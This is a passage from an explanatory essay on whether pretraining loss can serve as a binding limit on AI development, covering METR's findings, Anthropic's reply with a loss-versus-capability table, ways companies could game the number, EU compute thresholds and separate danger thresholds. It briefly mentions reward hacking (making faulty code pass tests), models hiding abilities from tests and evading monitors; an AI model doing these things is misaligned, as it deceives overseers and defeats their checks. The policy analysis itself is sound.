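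Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the multiple at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its earlier progress had been steadier. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but doesn't rule it out.

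More oddly, measures of what finished models can do show no matching change in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index, but dates it to April 2024. OpenAI's loss hardly moved during that period, so someone who tracked only loss would have missed the rise of reasoning models. Mowshowitz points out that the loss was nearly the same for GPT-4 and for GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The accelerations in the two measures are therefore nearly two years apart.

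Techkoll describes an explanation that three METR researchers offer as a hypothesis. Models may differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. Loss depends only on the first ability, but the index depends on both because most of its benchmarks let a model reason at length. If the researchers are right, at least two quantities have been driving progress, and they have grown at different times.

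### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and explaining why he wouldn't set a limit by loss alone. He calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main evidence against using it as a limit is a comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

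| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Kaplan attributes gains like this to large-scale reinforcement learning. Under the proposal, an agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the release of o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

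Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A good pretrained model will be fairly capable whatever its developer does next, but reinforcement learning can make a mediocre one much more capable. A sharp drop in a new model's loss therefore gives its developer good reason to look for new abilities, but if the loss hasn't changed, the developer still can't assume that the finished model will be no more dangerous than the last.

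Pachocki can accept much of this. His proposal includes "other measurements", and according to 杨 he concedes that later training can greatly improve a model's performance without lowering its perplexity. He and Kaplan differ more about where intelligence comes from. If reinforcement learning only draws out what a model learned in pretraining, a model with a given loss has a maximum potential, and a limit on loss would eventually hold back everything else. The figures don't settle this, because o3 may have been close to the maximum for its loss or far from it. A company could test the idea by giving copies of one pretrained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. If the gains levelled off on many kinds of task, the case for Pachocki's limit would look much stronger.

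Kaplan's evidence against one number relies on another, Anthropic's index, which, like Epoch AI's, depends on which benchmarks go into it. Someone who thinks intelligence isn't a single quantity has no more reason to trust a 22-point gap on Anthropic's index than a 0.15 gap in loss.

But Kaplan doesn't need to know how large the gaps are to show that loss leaves out a lot. He only needs o3 to be better than GPT-4o at most things people care about, which individual benchmark results can show without an index. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 depends more on the choice of benchmarks. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as helping it use that knowledge. GPT-4.5, with its lower loss, might therefore lead on a test of obscure facts while o3 leads on hard mathematics. An index that gave enough weight to facts could rank GPT-4.5 first.

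### What companies would do under a limit

One of the three drawbacks Kaplan identifies is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The other two arise because any limit changes what companies work on. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that a limit on loss would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers didn't intend, such as making a faulty program pass its tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the pause to invent better training methods and progress might then jump when the limit rose.

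Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among downloadable reasoning models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index at a fixed perplexity rise about 52% as fast as the best scores, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. The leading models of all kinds have been gaining about 14 points a year. If the same percentage applied to them, they would still gain about 7 points a year, roughly the pace before reasoning models arrived.

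Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. The slowdown could be greater than that, because gains from reinforcement learning might run out on a fixed pretrained model. Some downloadable models may also have improved by learning from the answers of stronger ones, and a limit would leave fewer stronger models to learn from.

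Kaplan's remaining drawback is that companies could change the number without changing the model much, for example by splitting text into more tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 500-character passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 120 for each. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and the second appears to have almost reached Pachocki's danger range. Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this particular problem, because both models then get 0.24.

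The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI tests its models on its own code and Anthropic uses its own data, so Kaplan says that outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A shared test would need text that no company had trained on, and an independent body would have to keep it secret. Even then, a company near the limit could leave some code out of pretraining and train the model on it during the second stage. This would raise the measured loss, though the finished model might be just as good at programming.

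Companies usually have a reason to make their models look more capable than they are, but a binding limit would encourage them to do the opposite. Anthropic's index has this problem too, because a company could lower its model's score by not preparing it for a few of the benchmarks and still sell a very capable system.

Despite these weaknesses, a single number has advantages. Everyone can see whether a model is above or below 0.70, whereas a company can argue for months about whether a set of test results shows a dangerous ability. Loss on a fixed text also stays useful for years, while benchmarks soon become too easy. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit could take effect before a dangerous model is finished. At that stage, the model may also have less opportunity to hide its abilities, because the test records the probabilities it assigns rather than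 asking it to carry out a task.

### A limit on computing power

Governments have already used a number that is even easier to check. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model doesn't belong in this group, and the European Commission can add models that took less computing to train.

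By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 18 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and a regulator can check it against the number of chips and the time they ran.

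The disadvantage of limiting computing power is that it is an input to a model rather than a measure of the result. If researchers find a way to reach the same loss with half the computing, developers can build a better model without crossing the threshold. A limit on loss would reflect that improvement. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to computing power because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing more efficiently. Faisal reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far below outsiders' estimates.

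Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI largely assumed greater ability would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer. That warning fits the gains from GPT-4o to o3. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but OpenAI's figures for 2026 contradict this. Within two years, a rule that ignored either reinforcement learning or pretraining would have missed a major source of progress.

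A crude threshold is less harmful in the EU law than it would be in Pachocki's proposal, because crossing the EU threshold brings extra duties but doesn't stop development. If the law covers a harmless model by mistake, its developer does some unnecessary testing, whereas if a limit on loss stops a harmless model, people lose whatever that model would have done for them. A limit that stops development therefore needs a better measurement behind it than one that only adds duties.

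### Separate thresholds and how to combine them

AI companies' safety frameworks show how to set limits without a measure of general ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has separate thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. One biological threshold is whether a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. One self-improvement threshold is whether the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer. Because each threshold concerns a specific danger, a company can match the safeguard to it, for example by blocking certain biology questions without making the model worse at tax law.

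Separate thresholds also catch differences that an overall score hides. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but that in software engineering Fable scores 167 and Astra 164. A limit of 165 on the overall index would stop Astra and allow Fable, even though Fable scores higher in software engineering, which is probably closer to the work of improving AI.

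But the list covers only the abilities that developers choose to include. OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework, from December 2023, but dropped it as a tracked category in the 2025 version. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could out-persuade champion debaters. Developers might at least have inferred from a fall in loss that unlisted abilities could be changing. Separate thresholds can also fail when several modest abilities combine, as in the attack that needs both a stolen password and a software flaw.

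Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, combines general and specific measures. Companies would track a score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, test directly whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and measure how much AI is accelerating AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing similar figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power.

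The last two measures in Kaplan's plan are closer to what he says he wants to prevent, AI improving itself without human oversight, and they don't require anyone to decide how intelligent a model is. Another Anthropic proposal, from chief executive Dario Amodei, goes further in this direction by having companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Days are easy to count, but companies would still need some measure of ability to decide which models the rule covers.

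If companies use several measures, they need a rule for combining them. Adding them up would bring back the problem of weights, because a good result on monitoring could cancel out a worrying one on AI research. They could instead agree to stop when any one measure crosses its limit. Like dominance, that rule needs no common unit or weights.

Acting whenever any one of several measures signals danger would lead to more false alarms. If each of three independent measures wrongly signals danger 10% of the time, at least one will do so about 27% of the time. Companies under pressure from competitors would be tempted to explain away real warnings too. They could reduce that temptation by agreeing in advance on which follow-up tests settle an alarm, and by letting the auditors decide whether a model has passed.
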